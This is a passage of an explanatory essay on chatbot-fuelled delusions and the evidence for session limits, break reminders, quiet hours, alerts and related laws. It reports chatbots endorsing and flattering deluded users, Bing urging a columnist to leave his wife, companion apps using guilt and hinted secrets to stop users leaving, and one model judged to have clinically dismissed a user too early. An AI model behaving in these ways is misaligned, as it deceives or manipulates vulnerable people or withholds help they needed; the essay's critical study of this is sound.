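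The four models that never recognised the problem changed too, giving fewer factual explanations and more emotional support as the user got worse. Shank's human listeners also became more encouraging as the conversation went on, but they grew uncomfortable at the same time and might eventually have left.

Some chatbots did the equivalent of leaving. The Claude 4.5 models advised the user to talk to them less or stop altogether on 23 to 28 of the 30 days. Claude Opus 4.1 ended the conversation instead of answering the last message, using a feature that Anthropic had introduced for the model's welfare, not the user's. GPT-5.1 recognised the problem but never suggested a break from the chatbot.

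Leaving early isn't always right. Sterna and colleagues thought Haiku 4.5 had treated the user's experiences as a clinical problem and told him to step away too soon, before it had enough chance to teach him about such experiences or help him test his suspicions. A man who only half believes his phone is listening to him may need an explanation more than a referral. If he gets a referral instead, he may look for a chatbot that will discuss the subject, much as Ms. Tennant went from one office to the next.

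### What length does on its own

Length can also affect a chatbot's accuracy when nobody is deluded. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) reports a test of three models on yes-or-no questions placed in conversations of different lengths. Microsoft's Phi-4 became more accurate as the conversations grew. When a conversation contained misleading material, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 became slightly less accurate with length and less likely to admit that it didn't know. So longer conversations don't seem to worsen every model's judgement.

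The effect of a longer history also varied by model in the tests on delusions. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro got worse, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 got better, and GPT-5.4 got somewhat worse from a much safer starting point. Companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently again. A user can't assume that a chatbot will stay as sensible through a long conversation as it was at the start, but a decline isn't inevitable.

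Most of these tests also used an interface for software developers instead of the apps people use, and that interface may lack the apps' memory and hidden instructions. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 56 conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5, but each conversation had only 20 turns.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies varied length and agreement independently in people prone to delusions. Costello, Ibrahim and their colleagues varied what the chatbot said in short conversations with fairly ordinary people. The studies of longer histories measured the chatbots' replies without live users, so they can't show how those replies would affect anyone's beliefs.

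Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychosis*, used simulated users and came a little closer to separating endurance from agreement. Delusion-related language increased over repeated exchanges, but less so when the chatbot adjusted its replies in response to signs of delusion. This fits the idea that a longer conversation multiplies the effect of each reply. But a simulated user doesn't lose sleep or have relatives to call, and its language may follow the chatbot's more closely than a person's convictions would.

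A proper test would need four groups. Participants would talk to either an agreeable or an even-handed chatbot, either for half an hour or for as long as they liked. The researchers would record conviction, sleep and contact with other people. If only agreement matters, both groups with the agreeable chatbot should become more convinced, and extra time with the even-handed one should do no harm. If lost sleep is the main problem, people with unlimited time should do worse with either chatbot. If longer conversations strengthen the effect of agreement, the group with unlimited time and an agreeable chatbot should do far worse than the other three, and unlimited time with the even-handed chatbot might even help.

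No ethics committee should allow researchers to give people at risk of psychosis a chatbot designed to agree with them. Researchers could still give everyone the safest chatbot available and vary only the time allowed. That would show whether endurance does harm even without much agreement, a possibility that Ms. A's second episode raised. They could study the effects of agreement separately, with healthy volunteers and harmless beliefs. Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle took about five minutes and three rounds. A version with thirty rounds would show whether people keep growing more confident in a wrong answer or eventually stop counting the chatbot's examples as new evidence.

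## Break reminders, message caps and other friction: what has been tried

Companies and lawmakers haven't waited for that experiment. Since 2023 they have introduced break reminders, message caps, closing hours, less flattering replies and alerts to relatives. These measures act on different things. At one in the morning, the man with the physics formula could meet any of the following:

- A limit on his time. A pop-up suggests a break, a cap stops him after so many messages, or the app shuts for the night.
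- A change in the text that shapes the replies. The app makes him start a new conversation or keeps no memory of old ones, so the chatbot is no longer continuing a text full of his claims and its own endorsements.
- A change in the replies. New training or instructions make the chatbot flatter him less and doubt the formula openly.
- Contact with somebody else. The chatbot urges him to show the formula to a physicist, or the company alerts his sister.

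A session limit can affect the user, the chatbot or both. Suppose an app closes a user's conversation after fifty messages. If he can open a new one straight away, the limit changes what the chatbot receives but hardly interrupts him. If he has to wait until morning and can then reopen the old conversation, he may get some sleep, but the chatbot resumes with everything it had before. An app that makes him wait and also clears the conversation affects both. Only the wait should help if lost sleep is what harms people, but clearing the conversation should be enough if the problem is that some chatbots get worse over a long conversation.

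### Microsoft's five-turn cap

The best-known cap was meant to keep the chatbot under control. In February 2023, while Microsoft was testing a chatbot in its Bing search engine, *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose published a two-hour conversation in which the chatbot declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. The next day Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, counting a question and its answer as one turn. Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge* that very long sessions could "confuse the underlying chat model". After five turns, users had to clear the conversation by clicking a broom icon.

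Since users could start a new conversation immediately, the five-turn limit acted almost entirely on the chatbot. Only the daily limit of 50 turns could make anyone stop for the day. Microsoft reported that most people found their answers within five turns and that about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages, so few users would have reached the daily limit. The most active user in Moore and colleagues' chat logs averaged 208 messages a day, counting both sides, or about 104 turns, so the limit would have cut that person's use by about half.

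The original caps lasted less than a week. In *The new Bing and Edge increasing limits on chat sessions*, Microsoft acknowledged that users had asked for longer chats and admitted that its internal testing wouldn't typically have found such long and intricate sessions. It raised the caps to six turns per session and 60 per day, then in steps to 20 per session and 200 per day by 25 March, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023). The daily limit of 200 turns wouldn't have affected Moore's heaviest user on an average day.

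### What a fresh conversation loses

Clearing a conversation removes the chatbot's earlier endorsements, but the user keeps his beliefs and may ask leading questions, as Allan Brooks did when he first consulted Gemini.

Starting a new conversation also removes evidence that the user is getting worse. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 gave safer answers when they had the whole conversation with "Lee", the fictional deluded user. If his app had cleared the conversation every few turns, each new question might have looked like idle curiosity.

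OpenAI has built a feature that could in principle get round this problem. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones for a limited time. In the company's own tests across several conversations, the summaries and related training improved safe responses by 39 percent in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent in cases of harm to others. But OpenAI designed the notes for those dangers, not delusions. A similar note might let a chatbot consider the man's formula afresh while still taking into account that he hadn't slept since Tuesday.

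### Reminders, closing hours and vanishing limits

OpenAI began showing break reminders in long ChatGPT sessions on 4 August 2025. The pop-up illustrated in OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) reads: "You've been chatting a while — is this a good time for a break?" It has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", but none for ending the conversation. In the same announcement, the company admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

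OpenAI did not say how many minutes or messages would trigger the reminder for adults. In May 2026 it still listed break suggestions among ChatGPT's safeguards, though only for "some situations". OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) announced more frequent reminders for teenagers in July, and in August the company launched a separate version of ChatGPT for people under 18. According to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches 'ChatGPT for Teens' With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026), teenagers see the reminder after 90 minutes of use within three hours.

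Counting minutes within a window is sensible because a user can't reset the count by taking a short break, but it would still miss a lot. Anthony Tan, who was an adult anyway, talked to ChatGPT for one or two hours a day over several months, so he would have reached a 90-minute threshold only on his longer evenings.

The teen version also has Quiet Hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable. This is much closer to a friend going to bed, because there is no button to continue the chat. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Teens* lists both Quiet Hours and break reminders as current features. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set the hours. Neowin's *OpenAI launches parental controls for ChatGPT to protect teens* reports that they can also turn off ChatGPT's memory, which changes the text ChatGPT draws on for its replies but doesn't limit how long the teenager can use it.

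But somebody has to turn these controls on. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, the advocacy group Common Sense Media writes that parental controls don't help most families because people don't understand or adopt them, a lesson it draws mainly from social media. Quiet Hours might have helped the 13-year-old girl in London whose parents found three months of chatbot messages on her phone, but her parents would have had to be worried enough to turn it on before they knew what was in the messages.

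While OpenAI was adding reminders, it was also removing a message limit that had nothing to do with health. In August 2025, free users could send GPT-5 ten messages every five hours before the conversation switched to a smaller model, according to BGR's *GPT-5 Is Available For Free To All ChatGPT Accounts*. A year later, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced unlimited text chats for free users, subject to guardrails against abuse, so that people could "keep asking, develop an idea, and get help when they need it". The change improves the service for nearly everyone, but for a man sending his three-hundredth message about gravity, it also removes an interruption that he would otherwise have had to pay to avoid.

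Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters, went much further with minors. In October 2025, after lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers who had used the app, the company announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations after 25 November. Until then it limited those conversations to two hours a day, and it lowered the limit as the date approached. Minors could still use the app to make things such as videos and stories. The ban did not apply to adults, who make up most of the published delusion cases, and its effectiveness depends on how well the company can tell users' ages.

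### Reminding the chatbot

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a reminder that requires no action from the user. In a long conversation, the company may add text to the end of the user's message. Anthropic's *System Prompts*, a page of standing instructions for its models, says this text helps Claude "remember its instructions over long conversations". It puts the company's instructions next to the user's latest words, which counters the influence of the earlier conversation.

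In its April 2026 instructions for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic tells Claude what to do if a user seems to be unknowingly experiencing mania or psychosis. Claude should avoid reinforcing the relevant beliefs, share its concern openly and perhaps suggest a professional or a trusted person. It should also watch for problems that become clear only as a conversation develops. Anthropic adds that reasonable disagreement with Claude doesn't count as detachment from reality, which matters if a user has found a real mistake in a textbook.

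UX Magazine published complaints that the reminders made Claude critical and suspicious partway through long projects, and one user called it "unusable for extended conversation". The article was hostile to the reminders and quoted people who were already annoyed, so it can't show how common the problem was. But conversation length is a crude sign of delusion, since a novelist and a man with delusions about a secret formula can both reach message 200.

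Reminders triggered by long use are crude, because most of the people who receive them probably show no signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of either. If 5 percent of users (an invented figure) talked long enough each week to trigger a reminder, people with those signs would make up at most 1.4 percent of those reminded. A mild pop-up may be acceptable despite that many false alarms, but a change in how the chatbot treats its user needs a more accurate trigger.

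Claude can also end a conversation. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) describes this as a last resort against persistent abuse, meant mainly to protect the model. The company directed Claude not to end a conversation when users might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The user can immediately start a new conversation or edit an earlier message and continue from there, which is easier than getting a friend who has hung up to talk again.

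The rules have since changed. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) found no mention of the feature in the published instructions for Claude Fable 5.1, though the model's answers to him indicated that rules for it remained in an unpublished part. According to a summary of the changes between versions that Willison, a programmer, generated with another company's model, Anthropic had also dropped explicit rules against inviting continued conversation and against repeating that Claude was willing to talk, though these may have moved to the unpublished part. Those rules would have been among the more useful ones here, because a chatbot that doesn't ask for another message at least lets a tired user stop.

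### Replies that disagree and keep going

OpenAI has published the most figures on changing how a chatbot replies. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut unsatisfactory replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65 percent. An automated test scored the new version as 92 percent compliant with the behaviour OpenAI wanted, up from 27 percent for the version released in August, which would mean 89 percent fewer bad replies. Clinicians found only 39 percent fewer bad replies from the new model than from GPT-4o. The smaller drop may be due to the different comparison or to more lenient automated scoring. The clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time.

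These figures measure only the chatbot's replies, and better replies may not change what users believe. OpenAI added break reminders in the same period but reported no separate result for them.

OpenAI also published a sample conversation with a user who believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The chatbot kindly and clearly contradicts him, offers breathing exercises and suggests a doctor or a trusted friend. It then says "Let's keep talking" and ends by asking which part frightens him most. OpenAI presented this as a good reply, and it may well be one for a terrified person with nobody else awake. Inviting him to keep talking is the right design if long conversations are harmless as long as the chatbot doesn't agree with the delusion. But if lost sleep causes the harm, the reply should have helped him get to bed.

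OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) imagines a user who hasn't slept for two nights and announces that he is invincible and can drive around the clock. The company wrote that ChatGPT might explore the idea with curiosity and so reinforce it. It planned an update that would have ChatGPT explain the danger of sleep deprivation and recommend rest. Such a reply depends on what the user writes rather than how long he has been writing. It could therefore reach Ms. A in her first hour without interrupting the novelist, but it would miss anyone who doesn't mention going without sleep.

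Hudon and Stip suggest borrowing techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis. A chatbot could respond to a worrying belief with reflective questions, "reality-testing nudges" and small experiments that let the user check a fear in ordinary life. Nobody has yet tested these techniques as a safeguard against delusions involving chatbots.

### Telling someone else

A listener who becomes alarmed can fetch help, and a feature of ChatGPT now imitates this to a limited extent. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains how it works for adults:

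1. The user names one adult in the app's settings, and that person has a week to accept.
2. If automated systems detect talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact, and proposes ways to start a conversation with them.
3. Trained staff review the case, if possible within an hour.
4. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message with the general reason and no transcript.

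The alert would do nothing for the man with the formula. Delusions don't trigger it, and he is delighted with his discovery and has no thought of harming himself, so his sister would not get a message. Very few of the messages in Moore and colleagues' logs expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm.

An alert for delusions would be harder to build. The man would have to choose his sister while he still trusted her, and OpenAI lets users remove their contact at any time. Ms. Tennant eventually came to believe her father was one of the conspirators and would presumably have removed him. Reviewers would also have to decide from a chat log whether strange messages reflected a delusion, fiction or religious belief.

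### What three sets of rules require

New York, California and China all now require timed reminders in some human-like chatbots.

| | New York | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | November 2025 | January 2026 | July 2026 |
| Who must get the timed reminder | All users | Users the company knows are minors | All users |
| Timing | At the start, then at least every three hours | At least every three hours | After two hours of continuous use |
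| Content | The user isn't talking to a human | Take a break, and the chatbot isn't human | A prompt about long use |

New York's law applies to AI companions, which it defines as systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a personal dialogue. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. California's law, SB 243, uses a broader test of whether a chatbot can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship. It lets people sue for at least $1,000 for each violation that harms them. Companies could argue about whether a general assistant such as ChatGPT falls under either definition.

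Both states also require companies to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. Neither law requires one for users who are losing touch with reality, and neither requires a conversation to end.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules that called for a pop-up reminder to pause after two hours and told companies not to obstruct users who wanted to leave an emotional companion service. The rule against obstruction may matter as much as the reminder, since pleading with a user to stay is the opposite of what a tired friend does.

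The American laws would have done little for Allan Brooks. He was an adult, so California's break reminder wouldn't have applied to him. New York's notice would have reminded him several times a day that ChatGPT wasn't human, which he already knew. His mistake was about mathematics, and perhaps he found the results more believable because they came from a computer. The notice is better suited to someone who thinks a chatbot has become conscious, though even that person may already have an explanation for why the company would deny it.

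No published study shows that a reminder, cap, closing hour or alert has weakened a delusion or stopped one from forming. Nobody knows how much use is safe either, so the thresholds of 90 minutes, two hours and three hours are guesses. Hudon and Stip called for research on whether risk rises with hours of use, particularly at night and among vulnerable people. The closest evidence comes from gambling, video games and phones, where companies and governments have been using such measures for longer.

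### Breaks that make gamblers want to play

Online casinos have tested a message much like OpenAI's. Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths studied customers of an Austrian gambling site who saw a pop-up after 1,000 consecutive slot-machine games. When the pop-up only told players how many games they had played and asked whether they wanted to go on, 0.67 percent stopped. Adding a note that few people play so long and that the chance of winning doesn't improve with time raised this to 1.39 percent.

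So about 99 in 100 players carried on either way. Players who reached 1,000 games had, by definition, not wanted to stop, and the same is true of anyone who triggers a chatbot's reminder. The comparison is imperfect, since a user who clicks "Keep chatting" may leave ten minutes later because of the reminder. But the study gives reason to expect little from a polite pop-up, and some reason to think that adding information would help. The man with the formula might pay more attention to a message showing that he had asked about the same idea nine nights in a row.

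A compulsory break can even make people more eager to continue. Alex Blaszczynski and colleagues had 141 university students play computer blackjack for 15 minutes. Some played straight through, while others had to stop partway for three or eight minutes, with no message and nothing else to do. The students who had waited eight minutes reported stronger cravings to gamble than those who hadn't stopped. Blaszczynski's team thought a break without a message might leave people dwelling on the game they wanted to get back to.

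Most of these students were presumably not problem gamblers, craving blackjack is different from being convinced of a belief, and eight minutes is much shorter than a night's sleep. The result is still relevant to short enforced pauses, because a man whose app locks for ten minutes in the middle of a derivation will probably keep working on the derivation. As the overnight illustration showed, a break helps only if some doubt returns during it. Blaszczynski's result suggests that a useful break should either be long enough for something else to happen or include another activity.

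### Limits on gaming time

China has run the largest experiment in forcing people to stop playing. From late 2019 it limited players under 18 to 90 minutes of online games a day, or three hours on public holidays, and banned them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. David Zendle and colleagues (2023) checked the effect using records of more than seven billion hours of play in China, from games built with one company's software. They looked for accounts with heavy play, meaning more than four hours a day on at least six days in a week.

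The researchers found no credible evidence that heavy play had become less common after the rules began. An account was 1.14 times as likely to be used for heavy play in any given week as before.

A serious weakness is that the records didn't show players' ages. If most of the accounts belonged to adults, whom the rules didn't restrict, a real drop among children could have gone unnoticed in the total. Zendle and colleagues also studied only one part of the games industry, using data from before China tightened the limit to about three hours a week in 2021. Their results show only that a national limit, which companies had to enforce, had no visible effect on heavy play overall. Some children got round it by borrowing an adult's account.

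South Korea's rule was more like a listener's bedtime. From November 2011, it barred children under 16 from playing online computer games between midnight and 6 a.m. Changjun Lee, Hongbum Kim and Ahreum Hong (2017) estimated that this gave them about a minute and a half of extra sleep. The government abolished the rule at the start of 2022. By then, many children were playing on phones, which the rule had never covered.

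An average can hide a larger effect on a few people. If only one child in forty had been playing after midnight and each of them gained an hour, the average would also rise by a minute and a half. The concern about delusions is with the few heavy users, so the Korean result is less discouraging than it sounds, although nobody has shown that the gains were concentrated in a few children.

Switching is probably easy with chatbots too. A child who couldn't play one game at midnight could find another screen, and a person shut out of ChatGPT can open Gemini or Claude. Some spiralists had already written descriptions of their chatbot's persona so that they could recreate it on another company's model. But most users have no such description ready, and the new chatbot would begin without the long conversation. A cap at one company might therefore help even if the man stayed awake and switched,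 because he would have to re-explain his formula from the beginning to a chatbot that hadn't yet praised it.

### Phone limits that people choose

TikTok's default time limit for teenagers shows how little a reminder can do. After an hour of videos in a day, the app asked them to enter a passcode to continue. According to internal documents that became public in a Kentucky lawsuit in 2024, the tool reduced use from 108.5 minutes a day to 107.

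People use their phones less when they can set their own limits. In a study of about 2,000 American phone users, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song gave a randomly chosen group an app that let them set daily limits on their use of social media and similar apps. Over twelve weeks, that group used those apps 22 minutes a day less than the others, a 16 percent difference that the limits probably caused. But the participants had agreed to join a study of their phone use, and many thought they used their phones too much.

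A delay of a few seconds can also reduce app use. David Grüning, Frederik Riedel and Philipp Lorenz-Spreen studied 280 users of *one sec*, an app that makes people wait before an app they have selected opens and then asks whether they still want to open it. The users gave up 36 percent of their attempts. By the sixth week, they were also trying to open the selected apps 37 percent less often than in the first. In a follow-up experiment, the option to cancel had the strongest effect and the delay also helped, but a message encouraging people to reflect did not.

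This suggests an easy improvement to OpenAI's reminder, which prompts people to reflect but has no button for stopping. It could include one that saves the conversation and closes it until morning. But many people open social media out of habit, which is fairly easy to interrupt. The man with the formula opens the chatbot on purpose, so a few seconds' wait may only irritate him.

Self-imposed limits have a similar problem, because they depend on the user wanting to stop. Brooks believed for three weeks that he was doing the most important work of his life, so he had no reason to limit it. Such limits seem better suited to people who have recovered and know what an episode is like. Between her two episodes, Ms. A might have agreed to have the app lock at eleven on any night after a long shift or a flight.

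## When limiting a conversation is justified

Between her two episodes, Ms. A could have agreed to a limit for her own sake. The man with the physics formula has not agreed to one. He is an adult who enjoys his conversations and thinks they matter. No trial shows that a limit would weaken his belief, so imposing one would inconvenience many people and might help a few.

### Reasons to step in

For those few the benefit could be large, because delusions sometimes end in suicide or violence. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's Behavioral Health) describes a forensic psychiatrist in Sacramento who in one year evaluated about 30 people charged with violent felonies. Chatbot use had intensified delusional thinking in two of them before the crime, and both had developed messianic beliefs. She saw only people who already faced charges, so her count doesn't measure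 how often chatbot users become violent.

The usual reason for letting adults decide how to spend their nights is that they know their own interests best, but a delusion weakens that reason. During his spiral, Allan Brooks would have called himself busy rather than ill. Even John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century philosopher of liberty, allowed for such cases in *On Liberty*. He wrote that we may pull a man back from an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because he doesn't want to fall in the river. If the bridge is only risky, he thought we should warn the man and let him choose, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to reflect properly.

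A man spending his ninth night discussing a theory of gravity with a chatbot may well be too absorbed to reflect. A novelist finishing a book may be too, but most people wouldn't think she needs help. Mill's exception for people too absorbed to reflect therefore supports limits for some people, but it doesn't show how to identify them.

Competition between companies probably won't solve the problem, since users tend to prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. Pausing a conversation also inconveniences most people very little, because a question about gravity, for example, can wait until morning.

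Some safety researchers at OpenAI thought breaks were worth trying. According to MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, they took the idea from a March 2025 study of heavy users. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the company didn't take up the idea until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. The colleagues may have been right about the study, but while the company waited, users went without a measure that might have helped them.

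### Apps that resist a goodbye

Limits seem less intrusive given that chatbots don't always let people come and go as they please. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists the lack of natural endpoints as a potentially harmful trait, though its account of causes and effects is speculative. Some apps go further and resist when a user tries to end the conversation.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six companion apps. They ran 200 test chats on each app, saying goodbye after four exchanges and recording the reply. Across five of the apps, 37.4 percent of the replies were manipulative, with rates ranging from 13.5 percent on Chai to 59 percent on PolyBuzz. These replies made the user feel guilty for leaving, hinted at a secret, or described grabbing the user's arm. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, gave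 no manipulative replies, so a companion app doesn't need them to function.

The researchers then had 1,161 adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. When the chatbot replied with a plain farewell, people stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. When it said it wanted to add one more thing, they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Curiosity and anger helped explain the extra messages, but enjoyment didn't. Among 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about three quarters repeated that they meant to leave, and 43 percent were polite about it.

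Politeness kept human listeners in the conversation, but with a chatbot it is the user who feels too polite to leave. A manipulative goodbye from the chatbot can therefore prolong the conversation past *B*, the point at which the user wants to stop.

The extra time in this experiment was only about a minute, and the participants had used the chatbot for 15 minutes. None of them were deluded, and the apps were companions, not general assistants such as ChatGPT. Still, De Freitas (2026) predicts in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that such pleas will work better on people who are more attached, because leaving then means abandoning someone who seems to need them.

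A ban on chatbots manipulating people who say goodbye should come before any limit on users. It restricts only the company, and it helps people leave when they have already decided to. It wouldn't help the man with the formula, though, if he never says goodbye.

### Reasons to leave people alone

Reading, praying and arguing about politics can all strengthen a false belief, yet nobody limits how long an adult may do them. Many long chatbot sessions are also useful, such as when a programmer is fixing a bug at midnight or a student is studying for an exam the next morning. Stopping them after two hours would interrupt their work to prevent a delusion they were unlikely to develop.

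Lonely people have more to lose from a limit. De Freitas's review cites an experiment in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and a survey in which 3 percent of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from committing suicide. That figure is self-reported and has no comparison group, but even a much smaller true figure would matter if a cap cut off someone who was suicidal. In another study, daily texting with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than daily texting with an AI companion did. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* (2026) also suggests that the relief may not last. A limit might therefore help a lonely user who spends the freed time with other people, though at three in the morning there may be no one available.

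A determined user can also get round a limit. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) cites research showing that when the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users tried to rebuild their companions on other services. The people most attached to a chatbot have the strongest reason to do this, so a cap may inconvenience casual users while failing to restrain the people it was meant for.

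### When companies withdrew or changed a chatbot

In February 2023, Replika removed erotic roleplay from its app without warning, after an Italian regulator raised concerns about minors. Users complained that their companions had turned cold. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, studied 12,793 posts in Replika forums on Reddit. The number containing phrases linked to mental health problems, such as "I feel alone", rose from 4 (0.13 percent of posts) before the change to 63 (0.65 percent) afterwards. Moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

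Searching posts for particular words doesn't show whether the writers are in despair or exaggerating. When the researchers read 100 posts that seemed to concern serious mental health effects, only 34 explicitly mentioned a mental health struggle, and 32 blamed such a struggle on the change. In a separate experiment, users of companion apps imagined an update that made their companion cold. They rated how much they expected to mourn it at 51 on a 100-point scale, or 39 if the company let them switch back.

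OpenAI faced a similar reaction when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, and it restored the old model within days. Lai analysed 1,482 protest posts from 381 accounts and found that about 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o, while 13 percent described relying on it for things such as work. Users' rights were more likely to come up in posts about losing a choice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), which studied far more posts, found that people also discussed short notice and safety mechanisms that changed how the model behaved. Users might make the same complaint about a chatbot that suddenly becomes sceptical for their own good.

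Replika's users lost a personality they knew, and GPT-4o's users briefly lost the whole model. An app that closes at midnight and reopens at seven with the same companion takes away much less. The evidence from these events is therefore stronger against bans and abrupt changes than against closing hours.

Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors more closely resembles a permanent limit. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, call the ban much needed but report that several users described it as "absolute hell". In their analysis of Reddit posts, people who ended the relationship themselves showed more closure than people whose companion the company took away, though this may be because those who chose to leave were readier to do so.

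The most worrying case is a suicidal user whose app closes in the middle of a conversation. These studies don't cover that case, so a careful company should assume closing the app then could be dangerous. OpenAI already trains ChatGPT to give helpline numbers to people who express suicidal intent, and that part of the service should stay available after any closing hour. Some users would learn to mention suicide to get past the limit, but that is tolerable.

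### Where the figure of 0.07 percent comes from

The case for limits also depends on how many people are at risk. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Its chief executive had recently put weekly users at 800 million, so the estimate would mean about 560,000 people a week, as Raicu notes in *About chatbot psychosis*.

OpenAI described its method only in outline. Its staff wrote a detailed guide to how such signs appear in conversation, had outside clinicians review it, and used it to estimate how often the signs occurred in real use. The company called this an initial analysis and warned that the figure might change substantially. It also said that a system sensitive enough to be useful will flag some healthy people by mistake, but it didn't publish the error rate.

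That rate could greatly affect the count. If the system wrongly flagged just 5 healthy users in every 10,000, 5 of the 7 people it counted per 10,000 would be false positives. The true number could also be higher, because the system must miss some people. Even a correct count would include people who would have been ill without ChatGPT, so it wouldn't show how many delusions chatbots cause.

OpenAI also estimated that the signs appeared in 0.01 percent of messages. If the people showing these signs write about as much as everyone else, only one in seven of their messages contains any. A system that checks messages one at a time could easily miss them.

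OpenAI gave no new figure when it described further safety work in May 2026. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with a language model, found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076 percent of conversations, and signs that distortion had occurred in 0.048 percent. These are percentages of conversations, not people, and a distorted view of reality needn't be psychosis, so the close match with OpenAI's earlier number is probably a coincidence.

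### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a company builds a detector that catches 90 percent of users with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags only 1 percent of everyone else. Both rates are invented, and they may be generous. Researchers at UCSF and Stanford are still planning to study whether chat logs can reveal an acute crisis at all, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Using OpenAI's 0.07 percent, the detector would sort a million users like this:

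| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 700 users with signs | 630 | 70 |
| 999,300 users without signs | 9,993 | 989,307 |

Only 630 of the 10,623 flags, or about 6 percent, would be correct. Even with a fairly accurate detector, most flags would be wrong because 1 percent of healthy users far outnumber everyone with signs of illness. For half its flags to be correct, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about 6 healthy users in 10,000.

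If the detector's errors fell at random each week, it would wrongly flag about 41 percent of healthy users at least once in a year. In practice it would probably flag the same people repeatedly, such as the novelist or a man who writes about his religious visions.

A second check would help a great deal if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. With the same error rates, it would leave 567 correct flags and about 100 false ones, so 85 percent of the remaining flags would be correct. But if one automatic check wrongly flags a passage of fiction, another probably will too. Human reviewers would do better, but at ChatGPT's scale they would face about 8.5 million flags a week. Reviewing each for five minutes would take roughly 17,700 people working full time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that already can't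 keep up with disturbing messages.

The response to a flag must therefore be tolerable for people who didn't need it. There are about 16 false flags for every correct one, so a step is worth taking only if the good it does one ill person is more than 16 times the harm it does one healthy person. A more careful reply could meet that standard, because the novelist would lose almost nothing, but locking her account or phoning her sister would almost certainly fail it.

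### Comparing four policies

| Policy | Possible benefit | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cap for everyone | More sleep for users who don't switch apps | Interrupts work, study and comfort | No visible fall in heavy play after China's gaming limits |
| Reminders for everyone | A few people stop | Slight annoyance | About 1 in 100 gamblers stopped |
| Stronger steps after signs of a spiral | Reaches people who don't know they are ill | False alarms, and monitoring of private messages | Better replies in tests, but unproven detection |
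| Limits that users set while well | Takes effect when judgement fails | Very little | Less phone use among volunteers |

The stronger steps seem the most promising for adults in general, as long as they are mild. The chatbot could stop praising the man's formula, explain what would prove it wrong, ask when he last slept, and offer to save the conversation until morning. None of this requires a diagnosis, and he is still free to continue.

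A company could make such steps more reliable by checking its chatbot's replies instead of the user's state of mind. Moore and colleagues have already used a language model to judge whether replies endorsed delusions. If the company finds that its chatbot has called a user a genius forty times in one night, it can correct the chatbot whether or not the user is ill.

More drastic steps need stronger grounds than a pattern of odd messages about, say, a new theory of gravity. OpenAI has human reviewers look at conversations in which users seem to be planning to harm others, and the reviewers can ban accounts. A specific threat may justify such steps.

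Limits that users set in advance respect a person's choices better than any other policy, and they take almost no effort to offer. They rank second only because they can't help someone who has never had an episode and sees no reason to prepare for one.

Reminders for everyone come third, because they are harmless but probably do very little.

A cap for everyone is the last option to consider. If it stopped the same 5 percent of users as the long-use reminders reached in the earlier example, it would stop at least 70 other people for each person it might help. That is much worse than the detector's ratio of 16 to 1, and stopping someone by mistake does more harm than giving them a careful reply by mistake.

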